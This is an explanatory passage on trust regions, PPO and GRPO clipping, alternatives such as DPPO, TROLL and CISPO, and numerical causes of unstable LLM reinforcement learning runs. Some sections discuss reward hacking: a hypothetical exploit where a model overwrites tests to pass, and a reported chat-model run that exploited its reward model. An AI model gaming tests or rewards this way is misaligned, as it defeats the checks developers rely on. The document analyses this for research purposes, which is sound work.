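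Measuring the divergence exactly takes a lot of memory, because it requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, at every position, under both policies. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and 2 bytes per probability, storing the behaviour policy's probabilities alone would take 4.9 gigabytes for one answer of 16,384 tokens, the maximum length in several of Qi and colleagues' runs. Their batches held 256 requests with 16 answers each, so a batch of full-length answers would take about 20 terabytes.

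Researchers differ on how practical it is to compute the exact divergence. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the rollout and training software already compute the numbers required, so the calculation requires no extra inference if the system stores them. Qi and colleagues consider the full calculation prohibitive and approximate it, as do Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. These positions are compatible because the obstacle is memory more than arithmetic. Most developers avoid the issue by using PPO or GRPO, which clip the ratio for each sampled token instead of using F and the explicit limit.

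### The guarantee for long answers

TRPO's bound also fails on paper for language models. Developers normally don't discount the reward for a long answer, which means γ = 1, and the coefficient then involves a division by zero. Qi and colleagues derive a version for answers of up to T tokens with one reward at the end:

J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L(π) − 2ξT(T − 1)D²

ξ is the largest absolute reward, and D is the largest total variation between the two policies at any token in any context.

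The surrogate correctly accounts for each token's change by itself. Its errors arise only when a change at one token combines with a change at a later one, as when the model both rewrites more often and rewrites worse. An answer with T tokens has T(T − 1)/2 such pairs, and the penalty allows for an error of at most 4ξD² from each. The patch-or-rewrite example has two decisions and therefore one pair. Even there, the bound guarantees an improvement only if the model moves less than 4.1% of the way, although real improvement continues up to 52.5%.

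For longer answers, the gap becomes hopeless. Let rewards lie between −1 and 1, so that ξ = 1, and let T = 1,000 and D = 0.001:

2 × 1 × 1,000 × 999 × 0.001² = 1.998

No update can raise the average reward by more than 2, the difference between the worst and best possible scores. The surrogate's predicted gain is also at most 2ξTD = 2. Even a perfect update would have a guaranteed gain of only 0.002, so the guarantee is of no practical use.

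Yet a D of 0.001 is a very small change. Two policies with total variation D can share their random draws so that they pick different tokens with probability D, a fact Schulman and colleagues use in one of their proofs. With draws shared this way and a D of 0.001 per token, the two policies would write the same 1,000-token answer about 37% of the time. In general, the bound can guarantee a gain only if D is below 1/(T − 1), which is roughly the point at which the new policy changes one token per answer. At D = 0.0001, the penalty falls to 0.02, so an update with a predicted gain of 0.05 would have a guaranteed gain of 0.03.

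Training runs operate far outside this region. In most of Qi and colleagues' large experiments with total variation, their algorithm stops pushing a token further from the behaviour policy at a threshold of 0.2. Putting D = 0.2 and T = 1,000 into the formula gives a penalty of about 80,000. The theorem supports the general idea of staying close to the behaviour policy, but it doesn't justify the thresholds people use.

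Several authors have tried to tighten the bound. Li and colleagues consider answers of 4,096 tokens, with a maximum KL divergence of 0.0001 per token and a maximum reward of 1. The classical calculation gives an upper bound of 1,677 on the error. Their best bound, which also assumes that the total variation between whole answers is 0.05, reduces this to 4.1. They describe their guarantees as the first non-vacuous guarantees for long tasks, but 4.1 is still more than four times the maximum reward.

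Mao and colleagues use the fact that early tokens matter more. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, a change at the first token can interact with changes at 999 later ones, whereas a change at token 990 can interact with only 10. They therefore limit the average divergence over every opening stretch of the answer as well as the divergence at each token. This replaces one factor of D in the penalty with the limit on the average. If that limit is a tenth of D, the penalty in the worked example drops from 2.0 to 0.2. But the largest gain that the surrogate could predict also drops to about 0.2, so the guarantee is hardly more useful than before. The method may still produce better results for a given amount of change, but experiments would have to test that.

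Qi and colleagues prove another bound that does not contain T² at all:

J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L(π) − 4ξS

S is the sum of the total variations at all the tokens of an answer, averaged over answers from μ. They call it the average divergence, although it is a sum over tokens. The penalty based on S is smaller than the worst-case penalty when an update changes a few tokens a lot and leaves the rest alone. If one token in a 1,000-token answer moves by 0.1 and the others don't change, the worst-case penalty is 19,980 and the penalty based on S is 0.4. If every token moves by 0.001, the worst-case penalty is smaller, at 2.0 compared with 4.0.

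However, this bound can never guarantee an improvement. The surrogate is at most 2ξS, so the right-hand side is at most −2ξS, however good the update. The bound only limits how much worse the new policy can be, and a simpler argument gives a limit at least as good. The average rewards of two policies differ by at most 2ξ times the total variation between their distributions over whole answers, and that total variation is at most S.

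### Limits on updates in practice

Limits on update size can still be useful even though their guarantee is weak. Qi and colleagues tested whether the tiny learning rates already used in language-model training, around one millionth, keep updates small enough without a trust region. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already sometimes solve, so a stable algorithm should approach 100%, and took four gradient steps on each batch. With two methods that had no trust region, the model drifted steadily further from the behaviour policy until performance collapsed. Methods that directly limited divergence stayed stable and came close to a perfect score. Part of the drift came from numerical differences between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of large updates.

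Small updates also waste data. In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) kept training two models of 3 and 4 billion parameters on one fixed batch of rollouts from 1,000 prompts. Developers usually take at most about four steps per batch, but these models needed dozens to get the full benefit. One of them got worse at six steps, which a developer could easily have taken as a signal to stop. With more training, the token probabilities drifted far from the behaviour policy and performance levelled off. A tighter KL limit did not fix this and only lowered the best score the models reached.

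Chen and colleagues then used the heavily trained model as a teacher, and trained the original model to move towards it under a limit on divergence. On maths tasks, the resulting model matched or outperformed the teacher, with a much smaller KL divergence from the starting point. Much of the teacher's drift had evidently contributed nothing to its performance. A KL limit controls how much a policy changes but does not distinguish useful changes from useless ones.

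### Improvement by an exploit

Every J in this section is an average of the proxy reward, so the theorems apply equally whether a policy gets that reward by doing the intended task or by exploiting a flaw in the reward.

The calendar exploit is the best case for the theory. If the choice between an honest attempt and the exploit is a single decision, T is 1 and the penalty 2ξT(T − 1)D² is zero, so any update that makes the exploit more likely is guaranteed to increase the expected reward. If each update uses the full KL limit of 0.01, about 16 updates take the exploit from 1% of rollouts to 90%. The average reward rises with every update and reaches 0.92, by which point only 2% of rollouts solve the task honestly.

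Something similar happened when Qi and colleagues used their divergence-limited algorithm to train a 4-billion-parameter chat model against a learned reward model. Between steps 150 and 450, the reward rose from 51.32 to 70.27, but the later versions scored lower on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate benchmark in which another model judges answer quality. They attribute this to reward hacking and report the benchmark result from step 150.

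Trust regions offer some protection, because the total variation between two policies is also the most by which the probability of any behaviour can change. A KL limit of 0.01 on whole answers keeps the increase in any behaviour, wanted or unwanted, to about 7 percentage points per update. That could give a developer time to notice an exploit. But TRPO measures each step from the latest behaviour policy, so the policy can move by the same amount again with every batch. Limiting the total drift requires a fixed point of comparison, such as the reference model used for the penalty in the RLHF formula.

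A limit on average divergence can also miss large changes in rare situations. Li and colleagues prove that a small average divergence does not bound the largest one. In their construction, the two policies differ by a KL divergence of 1 in one context and agree everywhere else. If that context appears in 1 of 10,000 rollouts, the average is 0.0001. A coding agent could sharply change how it responds to finding a production password in its sandbox, and the measured divergence would barely change. If no rollout in the batch contained such a password, the measured divergence would not reflect the change at all.

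## Clipping in PPO and GRPO, and what it fails to limit

PPO keeps TRPO's surrogate objective but drops the explicit limit on divergence. In its place is a rule that the training code applies to each token separately. The code divides the token's probability under the current policy by its probability under the behaviour policy. This ratio is 1 before the first gradient step on a batch and moves away from 1 as later steps change the model. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* defines the objective as

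average of min(ratio · A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where A is the token's advantage and ε sets the width of the permitted range. With the common choice of ε = 0.2, the clip function turns any ratio above 1.2 into 1.2 and any ratio below 0.8 into 0.8.

GRPO uses the same expression with its group-based advantage. For a group of G answers, the original objective is

(1/G) · Σ over answers of [average over the answer's tokens of min(ratio · A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference model)

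All the tokens in an answer share one advantage, but each has its own ratio, so clipping can drop some tokens from an update and keep the rest.

### What clipping does to one token

In the calendar task, suppose the behaviour policy wrote "%" with probability 0.5. The permitted range for that token's probability is then 0.4 to 0.6.

If the rollout passed, the token's advantage might be 0.75. Inside the range, the objective is the ratio times the advantage, and each gradient step raises the token's probability. Once the probability is above 0.6, the objective stays at 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9 however far the probability rises. The gradient is then zero, so the token no longer contributes to the update.

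If the rollout failed, with an advantage of −0.25, the steps lower the probability while it is inside the range. Below 0.4, the objective stays at 0.8 × −0.25 = −0.2, and the gradient is again zero.

A token's ratio can also leave the clipping range in the wrong direction. Suppose updates from other rollouts pull the probability of "%" down to 0.35 even though this rollout passed. The ratio is 0.7, so the unclipped product is 0.525 and the clipped one is 0.6. The objective takes the minimum, 0.525, which still has a gradient, so the token can recover. Without the minimum, it would be stuck. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried this version in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* and found that it performed extremely badly.

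### Why ratios leave the range anyway

Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability ratio further once it is outside the clipping range, but it doesn't prevent the ratio from leaving the range or bring it back.

On the first gradient step, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect, so the learning rate alone determines how far the policy moves. A step of 1.5 in log-odds would raise the probability of "%" from 0.5 to 0.82, a ratio of 1.64. On the next step, clipping sets this token's gradient to zero, which leaves its probability at 0.82.

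The token's ratio may then keep moving, because all tokens share the model's parameters. If "%" also appears in similar contexts where its ratio is still inside the range, those tokens keep pushing the parameters in the same direction. Optimisers with momentum add to this, since they continue partly along earlier gradients. Wang and colleagues proved that a clipped ratio moves further outside the range whenever the gradient of the whole batch points that way and the step is small enough. They checked a million samples from standard RL benchmarks, and the gradient condition held in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. On almost all the tasks, some ratios exceeded 4, although the upper limit was 1.2. Their remedy reverses the slope of the objective outside the range, so the token's own gradient pushes the ratio back.

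Even a ratio that stays inside the range does not limit the KL divergence, because it describes only the token that the model happened to sample. Suppose three tokens could follow "if year":

| | "%" (sampled) | "==" | "in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| After the update | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.499 |

The ratio for "%" is exactly 1, but the total variation is 0.30 and the KL divergence is 1.5. As the probability of "==" approaches zero, the KL divergence grows without limit. Wang and colleagues prove this for any choice with at least three options.

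### Early evidence on whether clipping matters

Clipping seemed essential in the original PPO experiments. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* reports results on seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The score was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and 0.74 with the best version of a KL penalty. With neither, it was −0.39, because of a very low score on one task.

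Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, then looked at the code. They found nine additions in the standard PPO implementation that its paper barely described or left out, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate over time. They trained PPO and TRPO with and without such additions, tuned each version separately and trained at least 80 agents for each estimate. Average rewards on three simulated bodies were:

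| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without additions | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with additions, no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The additions usually mattered more than the choice between PPO and TRPO. Engstrom and colleagues go somewhat further, saying that the core algorithm makes no significant difference once the additions are the same. That doesn't fit their Humanoid results, where TRPO with the additions beat PPO with the same additions by 28%.

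PPO without clipping did about as well as PPO with it on Humanoid and 13% worse on Walker2d, whereas it had collapsed in the original experiments. Tuning probably explains much of this difference. The original comparison kept the learning rate fixed, but the tuned versions without clipping used learning rates five to eight times lower than the clipped ones, and smaller steps can partly substitute for clipping.

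In the same runs, the largest ratios regularly exceeded the clipping limit, but the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small. This shows that the KL theorem describes a possibility more than a typical outcome. However, these were tuned runs on robot control tasks, using networks with two 64-unit layers, so the result may not hold for large language models, which choose among more than 100,000 tokens.

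### Rare tokens and common tokens

Clipping limits changes in probability much more tightly for tokens that were unlikely to begin with. Qi and colleagues illustrate this with two changes in the same context. One token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, a ratio of 100. Clipping blocks any further increase, although less than 0.01 of the probability has moved. The other token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of 0.81. Clipping allows this change because the ratio is just inside the clipping range, although 0.19 of the probability has moved.

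This is because a ratio limit of 20% lets each token's probability change by 20% of its starting value. The rare token reaches its limit at 0.00012, while the common one can fall to 0.79. A token that starts above 0.83 cannot reach the upper limit.

The ratio is connected to the trust region because total variation equals half the average of |ratio − 1| over tokens drawn from the behaviour policy. Clipping, however, tests the ratio for a single sampled token, not the average. One sample may be informative when there are few possible actions, but a language model's vocabulary has a long tail of rare tokens, whose ratios can change greatly even when their probabilities change by only a small absolute amount.

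Qi and colleagues tested whether this slows learning by training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems with GRPO and removing clipping only for tokens whose original probability was below 0.1. The model learned substantially faster. In the ordinary GRPO run, most of the clipped tokens had a probability below 0.15.

They also list the tokens that clipping blocked most often in a 4-billion-parameter model. The lists contain numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which they take as a sign that clipping interferes with reasoning. This is weaker evidence, because the lists also contain "the", "to" and commas, and any such count will tend to include whatever is frequent in mathematical text.

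### Six replacements

The simplest change is to raise the upper limit. DAPO's "clip-higher" rule sets the lower and upper limits separately, typically at 0.8 and 1.28. A token with probability 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128 instead of 0.012 before clipping blocks it. This loosens the rule slightly, but the allowed increase is still proportional to the token's starting probability.

CISPO keeps every token's gradient but caps the ratio that multiplies it. Without the cap, a token's gradient is its ratio times its advantage times ∇log π. With a cap of 3, the rare token in the example is weighted by 3 instead of 100. The cap limits how much a token contributes to one update, but the token can contribute again at every step, so nothing limits how far its probability moves.

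GSPO replaces the separate token ratios with their geometric mean over the whole answer, which keeps the number manageable for long answers, and clips the answer as a unit. The permitted range must be much narrower than for single tokens, because a 1,000-token answer with a geometric mean of 1.2 has become about 10⁷⁹ times as likely. Averaging also reduces the influence of one erratic token, but it lets opposite changes cancel. An answer in which 500 tokens double in probability and 500 halve has a GSPO ratio of 1.

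Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), from Qi and colleagues, keeps PPO's structure but blocks a token only if the update is already moving it away from the behaviour policy and the divergence exceeds a threshold δ. Computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so the usual version groups together all tokens other than the sampled one. The total variation then reduces to the absolute change in the sampled token's probability.

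The table applies these token-level rules to the two-token example, with a positive advantage for the rare token and a negative one for the common token. Qi and colleagues used all of these thresholds except the symmetric range of standard PPO.

| Rule | Rare token, 0.0001 to 0.01 | Common token, 0.99 to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, range 0.8 to 1.2 | blocked | allowed |
| Clip-higher, range 0.8 to 1.28 | blocked | allowed |
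| CISPO, cap of 3 | weight 3 | weight 0.81 |
| DPPO, total variation up to 0.2 | allowed (0.0099) | allowed (0.19) |
| DPPO, KL up to 0.05 | allowed (0.009) | blocked (0.18) |

With a total variation threshold of 0.2, DPPO still permits the large fall in a common token's probability that is its main example of what clipping gets wrong. At this threshold, DPPO never blocks a fall that clipping would allow. The change in a token's probability is its old probability times |ratio − 1|, so a fall of more than 0.2 always takes the ratio below 0.8 as well. For rises, DPPO is stricter than clip-higher only for tokens with starting probabilities of around 0.71 to 0.80. Any advantage it has over clipping must therefore come almost entirely from letting rare tokens change more. The KL version, or a lower threshold of 0.15, does restrict the common token in the example.

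Grouping the other tokens together also hides changes in probability among them. In the "if year" example, where "%" stays at 0.5 while "==" and "in" swap probabilities, the simplified divergence is zero. A second version of DPPO tracks the 20 most likely tokens and would detect the swap, but it performed no better in training.

*TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) replaces clipping with a projection. If the new distribution at some position is further from the old one than a KL limit allows, *TROLL* uses the closest distribution to the new one within that limit to calculate the objective. This distribution is found by taking a weighted average of the old and new log-probabilities, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. If an update raises the probability of "%" from 0.5 to 0.9 and the limit is 0.05, the projection brings it back to about 0.66.

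Unlike clipping, the projection keeps a gradient for tokens that exceed the limit. A penalty term then pulls the model's own output towards the projected distribution. The strict limit applies only to the projected distribution, because the model that produces later rollouts is tied to it only through this penalty. To save memory, the method stores at most 64 tokens per position, and five to ten usually cover 99.999% of the probability.

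Clipping-Free Policy Optimization (CFPO) uses a quadratic penalty. In a simple form of this idea, the objective for a token is

ratio · A − |A| · (ratio − 1)² / (2ε)

For a positive advantage, this objective peaks at a ratio of 1 + ε and falls beyond it, so the gradient lowers the token's probability where clipping would make the gradient zero. But a penalty on the ratio still restricts rare tokens more than common ones. In the two-token example, the penalty is about 24,500 times the advantage for the rare token and 0.09 times the advantage for the common one.

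### The DPPO experiments

Qi and colleagues first compared methods on the 1,460 solvable maths problems. The methods without a trust region collapsed, including CISPO and a PPO variant that calculates its ratios from probabilities recomputed by the training software. These differ slightly from the probabilities the model sampled from. DPPO also collapsed when the researchers changed it to use the recomputed probabilities.

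They then searched for the smallest restriction that would keep an unrestricted policy gradient stable. Blocking tokens with a negative advantage whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5 was enough. Such tokens made up no more than 0.5% of the updates. With a threshold of 0.8, training still collapsed.

This is good evidence that a few large reductions in token probability can ruin a run, but it isn't evidence that clipping misses them. If a token's probability falls by 0.5, the ratio of new to old probability is at most 0.5, well below the usual clipping range. Clipping would therefore stop the objective from pushing any of these probabilities down further, provided it measured the ratio from the right probabilities.

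The larger experiments used about 13,000 maths problems and five setups. One setup used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the other four used versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. The experiments compared DPPO with two baselines, CISPO and GRPO with clip-higher, on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), averaging scores over 32 answers to each question. DPPO learned faster and finished with higher scores than GRPO in all five setups. CISPO collapsed suddenly in one setup, and GRPO collapsed in another. The results are shown as training curves, so the gaps are hard to state precisely, and each AIME set has only 30 questions.

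In a smaller test on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, removing only the upper limit for rare tokens did not significantly speed up learning. Removing only the lower limit made the model learn much faster at first, but it later got worse as its output lost variety. Removing both worked best. Clip-higher therefore seems to relax the less important limit, at least for this model.

### The TROLL experiments

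Becker and colleagues compared clipping with TROLL under five training algorithms, including REINFORCE++, which normalises advantages across the whole batch instead of within each group. They trained on about 16,000 maths questions and tested on 1,024 they had set aside, as well as on a collection of seven maths benchmarks. The success rates for Qwen3-8B were:

| Algorithm | Held-out questions, clipping | Held-out questions, TROLL | Seven benchmarks, clipping | Seven benchmarks, TROLL |
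|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.0% | 69.1% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| Dr. GRPO | 65.3% | 67.4% | 54.9% | 54.6% |
| PPO | 60.2% | 71.5% | 50.8% | 59.1% |
| GSPO | 0.0% | 70.6% | 0.0% | 58.0% |
| REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 72.8% | 52.0% | 57.8% |

TROLL helped in most cases, but for GRPO and Dr. GRPO most of the gain disappeared on the broader benchmarks. With the older Qwen2.5-7B, more of the gain remained on those benchmarks. It was three to four points for every algorithm except GSPO, where clipping again did very badly.

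On programming problems, GRPO with TROLL beat GRPO with clipping by 7 to 18 percentage points across Qwen3 models. TROLL restricted about as many tokens as clipping did, so the number of restricted tokens doesn't explain why it was more stable. The cause could be the choice of tokens, the retained gradient or the pull towards the projection, but the comparison doesn't separate them.

### From test runs to released models

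The zeros for GSPO are a reason for caution about the baselines. Kwai reports using GSPO for Keye-VL-2.0, so the algorithm can train a working model, and the zeros probably reflect the settings of the TROLL experiments more than the algorithm itself. Similarly, CISPO collapsed in one of the DPPO experiments, but Qi and colleagues credit the method to the technical report on MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model released in 2025. A method that fails in one setup may work with a different learning rate, batch size or numerical precision, as PPO without clipping did after Engstrom and colleagues tuned it.

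So far, DPPO and TROLL have shown their advantages in experiments that their proposers ran on existing open models. Mathematics and coding are convenient for such tests because answers are easy to grade and seldom in dispute. They fairly test whether an update rule raises a given reward without collapsing, but they give much less information about agents that take hundreds of actions, where rewards are noisier and rare situations matter more. Qi and colleagues also tried a multi-turn Sudoku task and two abstract reasoning tasks with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and DPPO usually did better there too. Becker and colleagues tested only models of up to 14 billion parameters that use all their parameters for every token, and they leave larger models and other architectures to future work.

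The results support replacing the token ratio as a measure of change, but they don't yet show which alternative a developer should choose for a large production run.

### Rare exploits benefit too

Looser limits on rare tokens help any rare behaviour that earns reward. Suppose one token decides whether the model attempts the calendar task honestly or overwrites the tests, and the model chooses the exploit 1% of the time. If clipping were a strict limit and every batch used the full allowance, the exploit would reach 90% in 25 batches under a limit of 1.2, 19 under a limit of 1.28, and 5 under DPPO with a total variation threshold of 0.2. The looser limits would speed up the spread of a rare but correct line of reasoning by the same amount.

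The chat-model run in which DPPO ended up exploiting its reward model fits this pattern. GRPO's reward rose only from 36.7 to 45.2 between steps 150 and 450, and was well below DPPO's at both points. At step 150, DPPO's extra reward still corresponded to better answers. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 80.9%, compared with 77.1% for GRPO and 59.4% before training. DPPO's score is somewhat inflated because Qi and colleagues chose step 150 using the same benchmark.

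## Why long training runs become unstable

Engineers usually recognise an unstable run from its monitoring charts. The reward climbs for hundreds of steps and then falls, sometimes below where it started. The gradient spikes, or grows too large for the software to represent and training stops. Answers to the same question become nearly identical, grow until they hit the length limit, or shrink to almost nothing.

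Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, define stable training as steady improvement in both the reward and benchmark scores, without abrupt shifts in the model's internal state. Many failures begin with a gap between the policy in training and the policy that produced its rollouts. For each token, they split the ratio between the two policies' probabilities into two factors:

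ratio = (old weights, training engine / old weights, rollout engine) × (current weights, training engine / old weights, training engine)

The rollout engine is the program that runs the model to generate text, and the training engine is the program that runs it to compute gradients. Suppose the rollout engine gave the token "%" a probability of 0.50, and the training engine gives it 0.48 with the same weights. Two updates later, the training engine gives it 0.60. The ratio of this new probability to the rollout engine's is 0.60 / 0.50 = 1.2, which is the product of two factors. The training-inference mismatch is 0.48 / 0.50 = 0.96, and would be exactly 1 if the engines agreed. The staleness, which comes from the updates, is 0.60 / 0.48 = 1.25.

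### Stale data and oversized steps

Data goes stale because developers update the model several times with each batch. If they split a batch into eight parts, the model has already changed seven times when it learns from the last part. Asynchronous training, which *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as separating generation from learning, makes the data staler. The rollout engine keeps generating text while the training engine updates the weights, so one long answer may come from several versions of the model.

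Zheng and colleagues tested the effect on a 30-billion-parameter model, using hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. When each update used fresh data, a basic policy gradient with a correction for mismatch was the most stable method. When they made several updates per batch, they needed both clipping and routing replay (a method for mixture-of-experts models, covered below) to keep training stable.

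Overly large policy updates can also ruin a run. Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, note that developers usually avoid this with tiny learning rates and thousands of rollouts per update, which takes a lot of compute. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with a learning rate five times higher and batches one-twelfth the size, its accuracy collapsed to well below its starting level under GRPO, Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE.

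Their remedy, Curvature-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), predicts the effect of an update before making it. It estimates the change in policy as TRPO does, and the change in reward from a proposed step d as

g·d + ½ · dᵀHd

where g is the gradient and H describes how the gradient itself changes. To save memory, CAPO makes these estimates for the model's last layer only. It then drops the tokens whose proposed steps fall outside set limits. This removed about 8% of tokens at the early peak and under 2% for the rest of the run.

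With the aggressive settings, CAPO needed 30 times fewer rollouts than cautious GRPO on the MATH dataset and 9 times fewer on an average of eight benchmarks. Part of that reduction comes from the settings, which also made the other methods learn faster until they collapsed. CAPO's contribution was to prevent the collapse. Its theorem guaranteeing improvement is less useful, since it assumes exact values for the whole model and contains the same division by (1 − γ)² that makes TRPO's bound fail for undiscounted rewards.

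*CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) addresses a case in which PPO's clipping does not limit the update. If a token comes from a failed rollout and its ratio is far above the permitted range, PPO's objective keeps the unclipped term. A token with an advantage of −0.25 and a ratio of 10 contributes −2.5 · ∇log π, ten times its contribution at a ratio of 1, and a few such tokens can dominate a batch. CPGD replaces the ratio in the objective with its logarithm, which keeps the contribution at −0.25 · ∇log π whatever the ratio. It also adds a policy-drift term, a penalty on the KL divergence from the behaviour policy, which pulls a token's ratio back towards 1 more strongly the further away it is.

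In tests on a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ all collapsed partway through training when run without a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Adding the drift term to GRPO prevented this, as did capping the ratio at 3 for failing rollouts. This suggests that runaway ratios caused the collapses. CPGD also raised the model's overall benchmark performance by 11%.

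### Identical weights, different probabilities

The two engines disagree because computers round. Both add up the same numbers, but in different orders, and rounding makes the order matter. In BF16, the usual 16-bit number format for training, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 therefore gives 1, and adding another 0.003 still gives 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and 1 + 0.006 rounds up to 1.0078. (Real hardware often adds in higher precision and rounds later, which shrinks the problem without removing it.)

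Such differences can compound over a long answer. If the training engine gives every token a probability 0.1% higher than the rollout engine did, the ratio for a 10,000-token answer is

1.001^10,000 ≈ 22,000

If the errors went up and down at random, they would mostly cancel, and the ratio would usually stay within about 10% of 1.

The ratio of training to rollout probability tends to fall as a rollout gets longer. The rollout engine samples the tokens, so rollouts contain slightly too many of those to which it gives a higher probability than the training engine does. The average log ratio per token is exactly minus the KL divergence between the engines. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a divergence of 0.00064 for an 8-billion-parameter model. Over 10,000 tokens, this adds up to an average log ratio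 of −6.4, or a ratio of about 1 in 600.

In theory, developers can correct the gradient by multiplying each rollout's contribution by its whole-answer ratio, known as an importance weight. The result is right on average but very noisy, because most weights are close to zero and a few huge ones determine most of the update. In practice, developers cap large weights, discard rollouts whose weights are too large, or correct each token separately.

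*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) compared these corrections on the same 1,460 solvable maths problems as the DPPO experiments. In BF16, GRPO reached 73% accuracy in one software framework and 84% in another before collapsing. Correcting each token delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and accuracy peaked at 82% and 88%. Using whole-answer weights and discarding rollouts with weights above 3 kept training stable but slow, and accuracy reached at most 95%.

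Switching both engines to FP16 worked better. This older format also has 16 bits, but it uses more of them for precision and fewer for range. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.001. The mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller, and accuracy reached 99% with a plain importance-weighted policy gradient. The corrections optimise the training engine's probabilities, but users get answers from an inference engine like the one that produces rollouts. Greater precision also reduces this difference between the engines, which the corrections leave in place.

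Training runs can still collapse in FP16. In *Beyond Precision* (2026), an FP16 run collapsed much as the BF16 runs had, and a learning-rate schedule triggered by answer length stabilised it. Qi and colleagues observed that the mismatch grew before every collapse. For some tokens, one engine's probability approached 1 while the other's approached 0, even though both used the same weights. Training may push a model into regions where rounding matters more, which would be consistent with both papers. Higher precision would then lower the starting mismatch, and smaller updates would slow its growth.

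Mismatch also helps explain why methods that used recomputed probabilities collapsed in the DPPO experiments by Qi and colleagues. A limit measured from those probabilities restrains staleness but does not account for the mismatch.

### When rounding selects a different expert

Many large models use mixture-of-experts layers. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them and runs only the top few for each token. If two experts are almost tied for the last of those spots, a rounding error can change which one runs, and the layer's output changes abruptly.

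Ma and colleagues ran the same answers through both engines for a 30-billion-parameter model of this kind. About 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence per token was 0.0015, more than twice that of the 8-billion-parameter model without experts. Over 10,000 tokens, this corresponds to a ratio of about 1 in 3 million.

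Rollout routing replay records which experts the rollout engine used and makes the training engine use the same ones. The training engine still calculates how much weight each expert gets, so the router can keep learning. Replay cut the divergence to 0.00075 and made tokens with extreme ratios ten times rarer, but reduced speed by 3.45%. According to *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a production training framework, the record takes one 32-bit integer for each expert used, per layer and token. That comes to only about 15 megabytes for a 10,000-token answer with 48 layers and 8 experts per token.

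In one comparison by Ma and colleagues, GRPO without replay crashed at step 120, with a best average of 48.8% on four maths benchmarks. GSPO reached 66.8% without crashing. Ma and colleagues report that replay prevented collapse and outperformed GSPO across their experiments. Developers have also adopted replay. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls it the most important change for RL stability that is specific to mixture-of-experts models.

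Replay also introduces a different kind of inaccuracy. Suppose the rollout used experts 2 and 7, but after an update the router would select 2 and 5. Replay trains 2 and 7, so expert 5 gets no gradient from that token even though the model would now use it. *PR2* (2026) identifies this problem, and Zheng and colleagues describe replay as changing the policy that the update optimises. An alternative is to replay the training engine's choices under the old weights, which leaves the first update on each batch unbiased but does not reduce the mismatch between engines.

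### Discarding whole answers

Trust Region Masking, from Li and colleagues, deals with mismatch from any source. It calculates the KL divergence between the rollout policy and the current policy at every token, and discards the whole answer if any token's value exceeds a threshold. They discard the whole answer rather than just that token because the policies still differ at that point, and everything written after it depends on it.

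They tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model training on maths problems. With PPO clipping, the mismatch grew and scores fell. A limit of 0.05 on the largest divergence kept training stable, as did a limit of 0.001 on the average. When the limits were doubled, neither was enough alone, but using both together worked. Li and colleagues write in a lay summary for ICML 2026 that the method "completely eliminates training collapse". That claim goes well beyond the evidence, which comes from one model and includes limits that failed.

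The method also favours short answers. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the limit, the method keeps 90% of 1,000-token answers but only 37% of 10,000-token answers. Li and colleagues propose variants that adjust for length.

Li and colleagues' main theoretical guarantee requires the divergence to stay below the threshold in every context the model can reach. When this condition holds, the method has no answers to discard, so if it does discard any, the guarantee no longer applies. They acknowledge this and recommend treating an acceptance rate below 70% as a warning. They also prove a weaker guarantee that drops the condition but subtracts the share of discarded answers.

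### Loss of variety

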